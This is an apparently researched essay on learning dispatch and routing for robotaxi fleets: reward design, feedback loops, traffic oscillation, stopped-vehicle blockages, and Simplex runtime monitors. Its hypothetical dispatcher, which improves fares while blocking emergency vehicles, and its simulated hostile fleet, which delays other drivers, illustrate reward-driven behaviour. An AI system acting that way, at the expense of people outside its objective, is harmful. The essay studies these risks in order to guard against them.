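In the simplified design that Azagirre and colleagues present, a random draw decides which algorithm runs in a given hour, and the other runs in the next hour. A second week reverses the pattern, so that each algorithm runs on one Monday morning and one Saturday night. The analysts discard data from around each switch. In practice, most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, because the dispatcher can move drivers only by assigning them trips that riders request. The periods therefore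 had to be longer than four hours, and the experiment ran for a month across the cities Lyft served.

The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. Cancellations by riders fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the dispatcher everywhere in late 2021. These are the company's own figures, but the test was carefully designed, and the old algorithm had been tuned for years. An early version of the new dispatcher did worse. It overlooked some complexities of the market and recommended poor matches in a "nontrivial number of cases".

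Azagirre and colleagues call this the first documented ride-hailing matcher that learns in real time. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes another dispatcher, also used with real cars and passengers, that learns from live trip requests by the same kind of update and needs no historical data, so the claim to be first may be debatable.

Lyft's published results include no count of crashes, blocked lanes or stranded cars. That was reasonable in 2021, when a human driver dealt with them. Lyft's drivers could also cancel a match, for instance if they knew the street was flooded. A driverless car goes where the dispatcher sends it unless its onboard driving system rejects the instruction.

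### DeepFleet and the robotaxi simulators

The published models of Amazon's DeepFleet are trained predictors, although DeepFleet is sometimes mistaken for an online learner. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four models, which Amazon trained on recorded movements from hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. Each predicts what the robots on a floor will do next. The tests covered a week on seven floors that were not in the training data, and the models had to predict 60 seconds ahead.

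The most accurate model followed each robot and its nearest neighbours. Its predicted positions were off by 8.7 metres on average, and its error on the share of time that robots lose to congestion was 3.4%. A model nine times as large had a congestion error of 187%, even though it processed the whole floor as an image.

Amazon has announced that DeepFleet will improve its robots' travel time by 10%. The paper *DeepFleet* tests the accuracy of predictions and presents adaptive routing as a future use, so only Amazon's announcement supports the 10% figure.

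The recent work on learned dispatch for robotaxis uses simulators built on old taxi records. These simulators cannot show what happens on a street, but they let researchers give a learning algorithm a bad objective and observe the result.

### Rewards that leave something out

A learning dispatcher improves what its reward measures. In *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a simulated operator with profit as its reward learned to set prices and position 850 robotaxis in southern Manhattan. The simulation used demand from one afternoon and evening in 2013. The operator carried 73% of travellers on average, but 26% of regions fell below a 60% service target. The shortfalls were concentrated in areas with little demand, where people were also more sensitive to price.

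The researchers then fined the operator for missing the target. A second algorithm, acting as regulator, learned how large the fines should be for each region and hour.

| Simulated fleet | Regions below target | Passengers served | Operator's profit after fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 cars, no fines | 26% | 16,297 | $129,500 |
| 850 cars, moderate fines | 19% | 16,584 | $124,000 |
| 850 cars, heaviest learned fines | 16% | 16,908 | $117,400 |
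| 1,250 cars, moderate fines | 9% | 18,656 | $127,200 |

Fines worked in the afternoon, when cars were free to move. In the evening peak, nearly all the cars were busy, so the operator mostly shifted the shortage from one region to another. Service improved in two southern regions and got worse in a third. Adding cars helped more than increasing the fines.

A penalty for one problem can also worsen another that nobody is measuring. When Kügler and colleagues penalised fares above 120% of the historical level, the share of travellers offered such fares fell from 22% to 1%, but the number who gave up waiting for a car more than doubled, from 309 to 667.

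A reward that leaves out blocked roads is harder to fix, because the people harmed by the blockage aren't customers. A dispatcher might learn to keep ten cars waiting in a narrow street behind a theatre because they collect ten good fares when the show ends. If the cars block a fire engine, neither the fares nor the dispatcher's estimates change. There is no published case of a learning dispatcher doing this, but it follows directly from a reward based only on fares.

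Crashes are too rare for this kind of update to learn from, even if the operator adds them to the reward. Suppose the reward includes a $100,000 penalty for a crash. With a learning rate of 0.1, one crash lowers the estimate for that place by $10,000. If cars keep working there, each ordinary trip removes a tenth of the remaining reduction, and 99% of it is gone after 44 trips. If the dispatcher avoids the place instead, hardly any trips start there to correct the estimate, and the district may lose its service because of one unlucky crash. A smaller learning rate makes the reduction fade more slowly in the first case but makes the problem worse in the second.

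### Conditions unlike past data

Distribution shift occurs when the data an algorithm receives in use differ from the data it learned from. Online learning is partly a remedy for this. Lyft began its project in 2020, when the pandemic had made its historical patterns unreliable. Over one New Year in Miami, demand rose while drivers were scarce, and the estimated value of a driver rose above the previous week's level, then fell back within days. This is operational evidence that the method can follow a shift lasting several days.

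Slow learning is a bigger problem in a sudden emergency. At a learning rate of 0.1, the dispatcher needs seven corrections to halve an error, which might take a minute on a downtown block but an afternoon in a quiet suburb. Raising the rate makes the estimates jump with every unusually large fare, so the dispatcher in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* smooths its rewards and adjusts the rate according to how often it has data for a place.

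The dispatcher may also receive no data from the place that has changed. Suppose police evacuate a busy district because of a gas leak. No trips start there and no cars stand idle there, so the district's estimate stays as high as it was before. The dispatcher keeps favouring trips that end nearby, because it expects the cars to find passengers afterwards. Lyft's overlapping zones would reduce this problem, since the estimates for surrounding streets would fall and lower part of the district's estimate. Somebody still has to tell the dispatcher about the closure. This example is an inference from the algorithm, not a recorded incident.

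*MobiWave* (2026) is a method for moving idle autonomous vehicles to where people will want them. It trains its demand forecast and dispatch policy together, on the grounds that features which predict demand well may be little help in deciding where to send cars.

### Trying things out in traffic

A learner has to explore, which means trying different actions to find out whether they are better. Exploring in a simulator has no real-world consequences. Kügler and colleagues trained their operator for 20,000 simulated sessions of six hours each. At one session a day, a real fleet would need about 55 years to do the same. Any robotaxi company would therefore start with a policy trained in simulation and try only small variations on it.

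Researchers at Amazon Robotics have worked out how such gentle exploration could be done during operation. In Amazon's warehouses, shelves stand in dense blocks, and robots often have to move several to reach a particular one. They can carry the obstructing shelves to another block, which fills the travel lanes, or shuffle them within the block, which takes longer. A planner's settings determine the balance between these two options, and the best settings depend on the building and the hour.

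*Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that moves the setting up and down in a slow wave, with each cycle taking about 52 minutes. If more shelves reach the workers when the setting is high, the controller raises the midpoint of the wave. If fewer do, the controller lowers the midpoint. The wave has to be slow because a change in the setting takes about four minutes to show in the output. In simulation, this method beat fixed settings carried over from another floor or fleet size by 5.0% on average. When half the workstations closed mid-shift, it did 8.4% better over the whole run.

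The method and its proof of convergence both depend on output varying smoothly with the setting, so that small changes have small effects. This may be nearly true on a warehouse floor, but streets have thresholds. If a kerb has room for three waiting cars, for example, a fourth blocks the bus lane. The proof also assumes that safety monitors will clear any deadlock between robots, a job that may fall to a police officer in a city.

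What an algorithm learns while exploring can also affect its behavior after it stops exploring. When Kügler and colleagues trained their operator under low fines for high fares, it earned slightly less than an operator trained without fines, when both faced the same fines in the test. They suspect that large fines early in training, when the operator was still trying extreme prices, made its pricing permanently too cautious. Similarly, if the first robotaxi sent to a district gets stuck in a traffic jam, the dispatching algorithm might avoid that district afterward.

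All of this comes from simulation. There is no public evidence that a robotaxi operator lets a dispatching algorithm explore by itself on the road. Lyft's switchback experiment was a form of exploration, but people chose what to try and for how long.

### Data that the dispatcher has shaped

Suppose 100 people an hour normally want a car in some district. The dispatch algorithm uses the number of trips it last recorded as its forecast of requests, and sends that many cars. After a week of snow in which it records 60 trips an hour, it forecasts 60 requests and sends 60 cars. When the snow melts and demand returns to 100, those cars still carry only 60 people an hour, so the forecast matches the recorded trips exactly. The other 40 people an hour can't get a car, and they don't appear in the trip data.

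*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of predictions that influence what they predict, and mentions traffic forecasts as an example. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model. Every forecast from 0 to 100, including the forecast of 60, is stable in this sense and has zero error, so an engineer who checks only accuracy can't tell the good one from the bad ones.

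Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles down if the error measure is well behaved and the data shift only a little when the model changes. A simple case shows why the size of the shift matters. Suppose more cars in a district mean shorter waits, and shorter waits attract more passengers, so that

next forecast = 100 + e × present forecast

where e is the number of extra requests that each forecast request brings about. If e is 0.5, the forecast goes from 100 to 150, 175 and 187.5, and settles at 200. If e is 1.2, it goes from 100 to 220 and 364, and keeps rising until the operator runs out of cars. A negative e means that the forecast drives demand away, as when everyone avoids a road because a jam is expected there; if e is below −1, the forecasts swing ever more widely, which is one way in which routes can begin to oscillate.

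Even when retraining works, it always lags behind the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the model in use was fitted to data its predecessor produced, and that deploying it changes the data again.

A fleet also collects its data from the people who still use it. The worst case in *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) is that the people in the data confirm a prediction while the wider population does the opposite. For example, regular riders may learn to walk to the corner where cars tend to wait, which makes the dispatcher's choice of corner look excellent, while people who can't walk that far delete the app. According to the theory, however, retraining on such distorted data can, under some conditions, improve the guarantees about everyone else.

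This is theory, and Lyft's experience is some evidence against the more pessimistic readings of it. Lyft's dispatcher learned from data that its own decisions had shaped, and it still did better than the old algorithm. But an experiment that switches between two algorithms every few hours tests both on the same public, so it would miss a slow loss of riders over a year, which would affect both equally. Operators can guard against the snow problem by counting people who open the app and give up, as well as completed trips.

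### Several learners in one city

Each learning algorithm's environment is the rest of the city, including other learning algorithms. In *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing*, Toft, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used taxi data from San Francisco, Washington and Manhattan to simulate two robotaxi companies learning at the same time how to set prices and position their cars. Each company could see the other's prices but not its cars.

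Both companies settled on workable policies instead of endlessly reacting to each other, and prices fell by up to 27% compared with a single company. Waiting times generally rose, because two half-size fleets cover a city less well than one full fleet. In Washington, companies that learned both prices and where to position cars made a combined $13,461, less than the $15,114 they made by spreading idle cars evenly at fixed prices. The comparison favors the simple rule because fixed prices prevented a price war, but it still shows that learning does not guarantee a better outcome.

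This is the best evidence against the fear that several algorithms learning at once must be unstable. It is limited because the companies' algorithms were trained on the same evening hour until their policies stopped changing. In a real city, conditions change while the algorithms learn, and a third company may enter the market.

Dispatch algorithms can also converge on unsafe behavior. In the Manhattan runs, both companies' idle cars closely followed demand. Suppose a station has room for 40 waiting cars and each company, unable to see the other's cars, learns to keep 30 there. Once the algorithms have converged, the 20 cars that don't fit will block the road every evening.

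A regulator that learns adds to the difficulty. Kügler and colleagues had to train their operator under various fixed fines first, because training it jointly with the regulator was otherwise hard to keep stable. Learning algorithms can also interact within a single company, as Lyft's matcher does with the software that sets prices and driver incentives. Azagirre and colleagues write that launching the matcher required agreement among many teams, since it learns from any change that others make. If Uber matched passengers to Baidu's cars with an algorithm that learned in this way, the teams involved would be in different companies on different continents.

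### Can a dispatcher cause a crash?

An engineer could argue that none of this affects safety, because a car sent to a poorly chosen destination will still drive there carefully.

A dispatcher that learns while operating poses little direct danger, because its value estimates cannot steer a car and it can use only roads inside the operational design domain. Dispatch errors usually cause long waits or empty trips. No published case links a crash or a blocked ambulance to a dispatcher that was learning.

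Waymo's quickest remedies for floods and freeway construction zones were changes to where its cars could go. If keeping cars off certain roads lowers the risk, a dispatcher can raise it by sending more cars down them. Suppose some roads have three times the crash rate of the others, and a fleet does 10% of its driving on them. If the dispatcher finds that those roads are quicker and doubles their share to 20%, the fleet's crash rate rises by about 17%, even though every car drives as well as before. A crash rate measured before the shift would then be too low, and no software release would mark when it went out of date.

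The dispatcher's way of learning makes cars cluster, because it detects that a place has too many cars by sending too many there. In the worked example, 20 cars had to stand idle for an hour to bring the estimate down by a third. Lyft's estimates take nearby supply into account, which should shorten the delay. Until the estimate adjusts, the cars are exposed together to whatever happens there. The number of cars that get stuck at dark junctions in the next blackout will depend partly on where a dispatcher has sent them that afternoon.

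A dispatcher that learns from fares may gather cars where they are hardest to rescue, because fares don't reflect the distance to the nearest recovery crew or the quality of the mobile network. The operator can easily avoid this by adding both factors to the reward, and will probably think to do so after the first night of difficult recoveries.

Emergency services are the worst case, because delaying them can kill people who never ordered a car. There is no evidence that learning put the disabled Waymo car in the ambulance's way during the San Francisco blackout, but a learning dispatcher would have had no way to improve afterwards. Lyft's, for example, corrects itself using the fare, the trip's duration and the destination, none of which records who was stuck behind the car. Ali and colleagues list unclear responsibility among the risks of letting a remote service affect a physical machine.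 For example, if a dispatcher sends five cars to a street that should have received no more than two, and each stops correctly, all five logs will record proper driving even though the dispatcher made a mistake.

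## How a coordinated fleet can destabilise or block traffic

A coordinated fleet can make traffic worse when too many cars follow the same instruction, even if that instruction is sensible for each car. This can happen on a single street, as when five cars enter one with room for two, or across a whole road network. The fleet can overload one road after another if its cars move together, and close roads to everyone else if they stop together.

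### Two roads and an old reading

Suppose 1,000 cars leave a suburb for the city centre every half hour, each taking either a north road or a south road. On either road, the trip takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars that take it. If 500 cars take each road, every trip lasts 20 minutes.

Some of the cars belong to a fleet whose router sends them all down the road that was faster in the previous half hour. The other drivers split evenly between the two roads. In the first half hour, 510 cars happen to take the north road and 490 take the south.

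| Half hour | Fleet is 10% of traffic (north / south) | Fleet is 40% | Fleet is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 / 490 | 510 / 490 | 510 / 490 |
| 2 | 450 / 550 | 300 / 700 | 0 / 1,000 |
| 3 | 550 / 450 | 700 / 300 | 1,000 / 0 |
| 4 | 450 / 550 | 300 / 700 | 0 / 1,000 |

A chance difference of 20 cars has become a permanent swing between the two roads. When the fleet makes up 40% of traffic, its passengers spend 24 minutes on the road every time, while the other road takes 16. The road the router picks is always slower because the fleet's own cars slow it down. If the fleet's share of traffic is s, written as a fraction, its trips take 20 + 10 × s minutes and the other road is 20 × s minutes quicker. At a share of 1%, the difference is 12 seconds, too small for anyone to notice.

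The simplest fix is for the router to count its own cars and send half of them each way. Another is to damp the response by moving only a few cars for each minute of difference between the trips. Suppose the roads carry 600 and 400 cars, and the trips take 22 and 18 minutes. If the router moves 10 cars per minute of difference, the number on the busier road falls from 600 to 560, then 536, then 522, approaching an even split. At 40 cars per minute, the load overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. At 60, each swing is bigger, until the router has put every car it controls on the same road.

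The limit in this example is 50 cars for each minute of difference. If the readings are an hour old instead of half an hour, the limit falls to 25. Older information therefore requires a gentler response, as it did for the remote helper steering over a slow link.

Krall, Burg and colleagues studied a more realistic version in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021). In their model, drivers are more likely to choose a road the faster it appears, and a road that gets too full lets fewer cars out. Short delays in the route information do no harm. Beyond a critical delay, the swings in traffic between the two roads grow until one jams, nearly everyone takes the other, and that jams too. Solving their equations for traffic at about 85% of the roads' capacity gives a critical delay of roughly five and a half times the time it takes to drive the empty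 road, or about 22 minutes for a four-minute road.

Traffic data are usually much fresher than that, but they age while a car drives towards the road they describe. If a car is 20 minutes away, the data it is using now will be 20 minutes old when it arrives.

Krall and colleagues tested two remedies for delayed traffic information, and both can make traffic worse. When the delay was long, averaging travel times over a long period let the roads carry more traffic before they jammed, but when the information was nearly current, it let them carry less, because an average is out of date. Giving the information to only some drivers also helped when the delay was long, as long as enough drivers still had it.

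A little randomness doesn't always stop traffic from swinging between routes. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes a route planner that gave each trip its own set of travel times, randomly altered by up to 30% either way. If one route was more than 30% slower than the other, the planner still sent every rerouted trip to the faster one, so the swing could continue.

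The longest safe delay in traffic information depends on the rule for responding to that information. In *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009), drivers use the travel times of completed trips to choose between a bypass and a freeway with a stalled vehicle in one lane. Once congestion pushes drivers onto the bypass, oscillations always develop. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) models data choosing between two internet paths and finds that any delay causes oscillation, with older information making the swings larger and slower. That model seems to tolerate less delay than Krall's because traffic keeps moving to the path that looks better, however small the difference.

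All of this comes from models. No robotaxi operator is known to have made traffic swing back and forth between two roads in this way, and most robotaxi fleets are probably too small a share of traffic to do it.

### A new road that slows everyone down

Even with perfect information, cars that each take their own best route can all end up worse off. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the classic example in 1968.

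Suppose 4,000 cars drive from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute to cross for every 100 cars using it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The first route begins with its narrow stretch, and the second ends with its own. With 2,000 cars on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The city then opens a very short link between the midpoints, which lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to try it takes 40 minutes. Others follow, until all 4,000 cars are on both narrow stretches and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by switching back to an old route, because it now takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

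An operator that controlled all 4,000 cars could keep them off the link and bring every trip back to 65 minutes. An operator with only 400 cars has no reason to do this, because splitting them between the old routes would lengthen its own passengers' trips from 80 minutes to 83 while shortening everyone else's to 76. An operator with 1,000 cars would benefit from sending half of them by the old routes. Those 500 would take 82.5 minutes and all the other cars 75, so the average for its passengers would fall from 80 minutes to 78.75.

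### When one operator helps, and when it moves the jam

The operator with 1,000 cars behaves better because its own passengers bear more of the delay it causes. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change in a simulation of 1,000 daily commuters, some in cars that belong to a centrally coordinated fleet. The commuters choose between a short road, which takes 5 minutes when empty but fills quickly, and a longer one that takes 15 minutes.

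If each of the 1,000 drivers took whichever road was faster, about 755 would use the short road and every trip would take 16.4 minutes. The lowest possible average is 14.8 minutes, with about 600 drivers taking 12.2 minutes on the short road and the other 400 taking 18.8 minutes on the other road. To reach that average, a coordinator would have to assign those 400 drivers to the slower road.

In the simulation, human drivers have fixed preferences and learn only from their own trips. Some prefer the long road, which leaves the short one faster than it would otherwise be. A small fleet that minimises only its own travel time sends all its cars down the short road, which makes its own trips quicker and the human drivers' trips slower. Once the fleet exceeds about 25% of traffic, its cars would mostly delay each other if they all took the short road, so it moves some to the long one. Everyone's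 trip then gets quicker, and the human drivers gain more than the fleet does.

Jamróz and colleagues generously assumed that the operator predicts exactly how many people will take each road. Even then, the fleet could gain little when the roads were very congested. They also tried a fleet that deliberately slowed other drivers down. When this fleet made up a large share of the traffic, it caused oscillations and made everyone slower. But when people could join or leave the fleet, the hostile fleet ended with a larger share of the traffic than the selfish one. This result relies on a simplified model of how people switch, but it suggests that competition alone might not stop an operator from routing its cars at other drivers' expense.

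Simulated effects are smaller on real street layouts. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles on the road network of Ingolstadt, Germany. It replaced 40% of the human drivers with autonomous vehicles that learned their routes by reinforcement learning, each trying to shorten its own trip. The autonomous vehicles became 3.7% faster, while the remaining human drivers became 1.7% slower, losing about 20 seconds on a 20-minute trip.

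The researchers then changed the reward to

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to others)

where β sets how much the others count. To find the delay, they ran each day again without that one vehicle and compared everyone else's travel times. With β at 0.1, the loss to others fell from 1.7% to 1.1%. Psarou and colleagues also report that the autonomous vehicles themselves did better, but their gain rose only from 3.74% to 3.79%, with a spread of about 0.7 points between repeated runs, so this may well be chance. Doubling β helped the other drivers by another 0.1 points and cost the autonomous vehicles 1.3.

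Some vehicles still have to take the slower route, and their passengers might reasonably object. When only the most influential tenth of the autonomous vehicles used the considerate reward, those vehicles were 0.2% slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the rest were 4.2% faster.

The vehicles in Ingolstadt learned over 10,000 simulated days, or about 27 years of daily commuting, while the human drivers' habits stayed fixed, though real drivers would react. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* that simulated training can't be enough because nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes. They add that training on real streets could destabilise the traffic it is meant to improve.

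### How many stopped cars break up a city

A fleet that stops can do more harm than one that chooses its routes badly. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) uses percolation theory to examine what would happen if an attacker disabled many connected cars in Manhattan at once. Percolation theory describes how scattered obstacles, as they become denser, join into barriers that cut a space into pieces.

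The calculation begins with one road. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if they are within 14 metres of each other along the road, because a third car can't weave between them. On a kilometre of two-lane road with six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 such pairs, and each has about a 2.8% chance of being that close. The chance that at least one pair blocks the road is

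1 − 0.972^36 ≈ 0.64

Six stopped cars per lane is less than 5% of what the lane would hold bumper to bumper. More lanes make a road much harder to block, because a barrier needs a stopped car in every lane. The formula also fitted tests that used recorded positions of real vehicles and treated a random selection of them as disabled.

Vivek and colleagues then blocked each Manhattan street at random, with the probability the formula gave for its length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions were still connected.

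| Stopped vehicles per kilometre of lane | State of the street network |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Small areas cut off, most of the city still connected |
| About 13 | The network breaks into separate pieces |
| Above about 20 | Almost every road blocked |

The critical density of 13 corresponds to about 10% of the vehicles the streets could hold, or about 30% of those present in medium traffic. Above that density, people in many parts of the city can no longer reach a hospital or a fire station by road.

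No robotaxi fleet is close to being large enough to break up a whole road network. Vivek and colleagues estimate that this risk is negligible below about 2,500 disabled vehicles, and Waymo had 829 vehicles in the area of the San Francisco blackout. Local disruption begins at much lower numbers. In one simulated case, 2,500 stopped vehicles spread over Manhattan blocked more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

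The most important assumption is that the stopped cars are scattered evenly and at random. A fleet's cars would probably stop in clusters, which could make a blockage either more or less likely. If the 12 cars on the two-lane road all queue in one lane, the other lane stays open, but if two of them stop side by side, the road is closed wherever the other ten are.

The model also ignores cars stopped inside junctions. This is reasonable for random stops, since Vivek and colleagues estimate that such stops would affect about one junction in all of Manhattan. In a blackout, though, robotaxis stop at junctions because the signals there are dark, and a car in the middle of a junction can obstruct two streets. Some junctions also matter far more than others. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) identified the most vulnerable ones in Boston's street network.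 A fleet that gathered near those could cause serious disruption with far fewer cars than the Manhattan figures suggest.

Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing the cars among separate communication networks. With 20 networks, each serving 5% of connected vehicles, an attack on one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the city's road network. Dividing a fleet's cloud layer into cells could have a similar benefit if each cell's cars were spread over the whole city. Regional cells are better for containing an overload, but they would concentrate the stopped cars in one place.

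### Robotaxis stuck behind robotaxis

Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo cars stalled at corners in groups of two, three and as many as five during the San Francisco blackout, and many images showed them in a line while human drivers went past. The first car in such a line waited because requests for help were backlogged, and the cars behind it also had a stopped car in their way.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, pointed out that some robotaxis may have to be freed before others can move. If five cars are stuck in a line and all ask for help, the fifth can't move even if an agent answers it first. The agent has to start at the front, which requires software that can link the five requests to one blockage. Smith suspects that this is difficult when each car is treated as a separate case, though he was speculating about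 the cause and had not seen Waymo's system.

On 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo car at Lake Street and Arguello Boulevard instead of driving round it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report relayed in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). The queue stretched into the Presidio, the large park beside the bridge, while human drivers slowly realised that the cars ahead weren't going to move.

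A line of waiting cars looks to the software much like ordinary traffic, and pulling out round ordinary traffic is usually wrong. People make the same mistake, as the drivers in that queue did, but they eventually look for the reason the cars have stopped. The cloud layer could have identified the reason sooner, since it presumably had a record that the first car was disabled, and instructed the others to treat that car as an obstacle.

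Reports differ on how many cars were caught that night. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) gives dozens and quotes a witness who saw about 20. Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) gives around a dozen, while Waymo said "several". The witness's figure covers only what one person saw, so the total was probably above 20.

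Some of the cars ran out of charge. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* reported that some had to be towed as a result, and *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that clearing them took several hours. In its published statements, Waymo blames extreme congestion and unplanned road closures and doesn't mention batteries.

Standing in traffic is unlikely to have emptied a full battery. Waymo's Jaguar cars have batteries of about 90 kilowatt-hours. Assuming the computers, sensors and heating drew 4 kilowatts, three hours in the jam would use 12 kilowatt-hours, or about 13%. The cars that ran out of charge had probably entered the jam with little left. Dispatch software normally allows enough charge for the trip and the drive to a charger, which is plenty on an ordinary evening.

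When a car stuck in traffic runs out of charge, it blocks the cars behind it, which then wait longer until the one with the next-lowest charge runs out too. An operator could interrupt this cascade by keeping cars with low charge away from big events, but it would then have fewer cars available when demand is highest.

Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service, but it is not known whether Waymo's cars lost their connections. Philip Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo has too few remote assistants to free so many cars at once. He had said much the same after the blackout.

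Rose Peterson, a passenger, recalled "just a row of Waymos" and not a single normal car. Her account suggests that robotaxis, though a small share of San Francisco's traffic over a whole day, can make up nearly all the traffic on one street after a fireworks show. The 40% and 100% columns of the two-road example may therefore be more realistic than a citywide average suggests.

### A hundred cars that were meant to calm traffic

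Central advice can also steady traffic. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research project put 100 semi-autonomous cars in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) called it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway at that time.

The project targeted stop-and-go waves. These form in dense traffic when one driver brakes a little and each driver behind brakes slightly harder, until cars further back stop for no visible reason. In an earlier experiment, described in the same work, 21 cars drove round a circular track until such a wave formed. When one of them, an automated car, began to smooth its speed, fuel consumption across all the cars fell by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. The circular track favours this method because other cars cannot overtake the automated car or join from a slip road.

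*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner on a server that calculated target speeds for the interstate from traffic data. The data consisted of average speeds for stretches of about half a mile, updated roughly every minute and delayed by three minutes. The planner smoothed these readings into a speed profile for the whole highway so that cars could slow down gently before they reached a jam.

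Stop-and-go waves travel backwards at about 15 km/h, so in the three minutes a reading takes to arrive, the wave moves about 750 metres, nearly the length of a whole stretch. A car that obeyed the planner exactly might slow down in the wrong place. The designers therefore gave the target speed to a controller in the car as a hint about what lay ahead, and that controller set the actual speed and kept a safe gap. The two-road example had no second controller that could adjust the router's instructions.

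The best measurement from the test concerns a single car. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary et al., 2023) uses data from roadside cameras that tracked every vehicle on the test section of a public road. One automated car, driving differently in one of the four lanes, reduced both the speed oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles. The car's own local controller produced this effect, so the result supports the onboard half of the design much more than the planner on the server.

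The sources cited here give no measured energy saving for the 100 cars together. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), CIRCLES aimed to improve the energy efficiency of freeway traffic by at least 10%, and its evaluation relies heavily on models that estimate energy use from vehicle movements. That work checked the models against real vehicles on a test stand, which makes these estimates more trustworthy but doesn't show how much traffic on the interstate changed.

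A later analysis, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), generated more than 500,000 vehicle paths from nine weeks of weekday morning traffic on the same highway. The traffic was recorded from May to July 2024, and the researchers left out holidays and days with major incidents. The analysis therefore covers what smoothing could save on that road on ordinary mornings, not what the 100 cars saved in the 2022 test.

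## Limiting at run time what an adaptive system can do

The controller in each test car on Interstate 24 could choose a lower speed than the server suggested. Runtime assurance makes this division of authority strict enough to support a proof. A simple program in the car checks each command before the car carries it out. The proof covers only this check, so it holds whether the command comes from a tested release or from an algorithm that has just changed its own parameters.

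Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, favour this approach because large neural networks are too big and too loosely specified to verify directly. They would put explicit boundaries around the learned parts and prove properties of those boundaries.

### The Simplex design

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to replace control software while a system was running. A self-adapting fleet presents much the same problem, except that it replaces its control software continually.

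A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but cannot be verified, and a simple, formally verified backup that does less. In a car, the backup may do nothing except brake to a halt. A monitor checks the car's state and gives control to the backup when a switching rule requires it.

The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. For a pendulum balanced on a motorised arm, Nesti and colleagues estimated the range of positions and speeds from which the backup could still keep it upright, and the monitor had to switch before the pendulum left that range. A small rover's surroundings are harder to put into equations, so for the rover they used a set of simple limits, of the kind that can cap speed or keep a minimum distance from obstacles.

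The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it returns control the moment the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate so often that the machine becomes unstable. Designers can prevent this by requiring an extra safety margin before the monitor returns control.

In both tests, the monitor and backup ran in an isolated part of the computer, so that a crash, a delay or an intruder on the neural network's side could not disable them. A fleet operator would also need to update the controller and the monitor separately, because one mistake in a combined release can break both.

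### A request for 25 metres per second

Suppose a cloud service asks a car to drive at 25 metres per second (56 mph) when it has 40 metres of clear road ahead. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From a speed v, it needs

stopping distance = 0.5 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 6)

At 25 m/s that is 12.5 + 52.1 = 64.6 metres. If something stood at the end of the clear stretch, the car would hit it at about 17 m/s. Setting the stopping distance to 40 metres and solving for v gives

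v = −3 + √(9 + 12 × 40) ≈ 19.1 m/s

The monitor caps the speed there and passes on any lower request unchanged. The table gives the cap for other distances, and for a wet road on which the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

| Clear road | Cap, braking at 6 m/s² | Cap, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.4 m/s | 7.2 m/s |
| 20 m | 12.8 m/s | 10.8 m/s |
| 40 m | 19.1 m/s | 16.0 m/s |
| 80 m | 28.1 m/s | 23.4 m/s |

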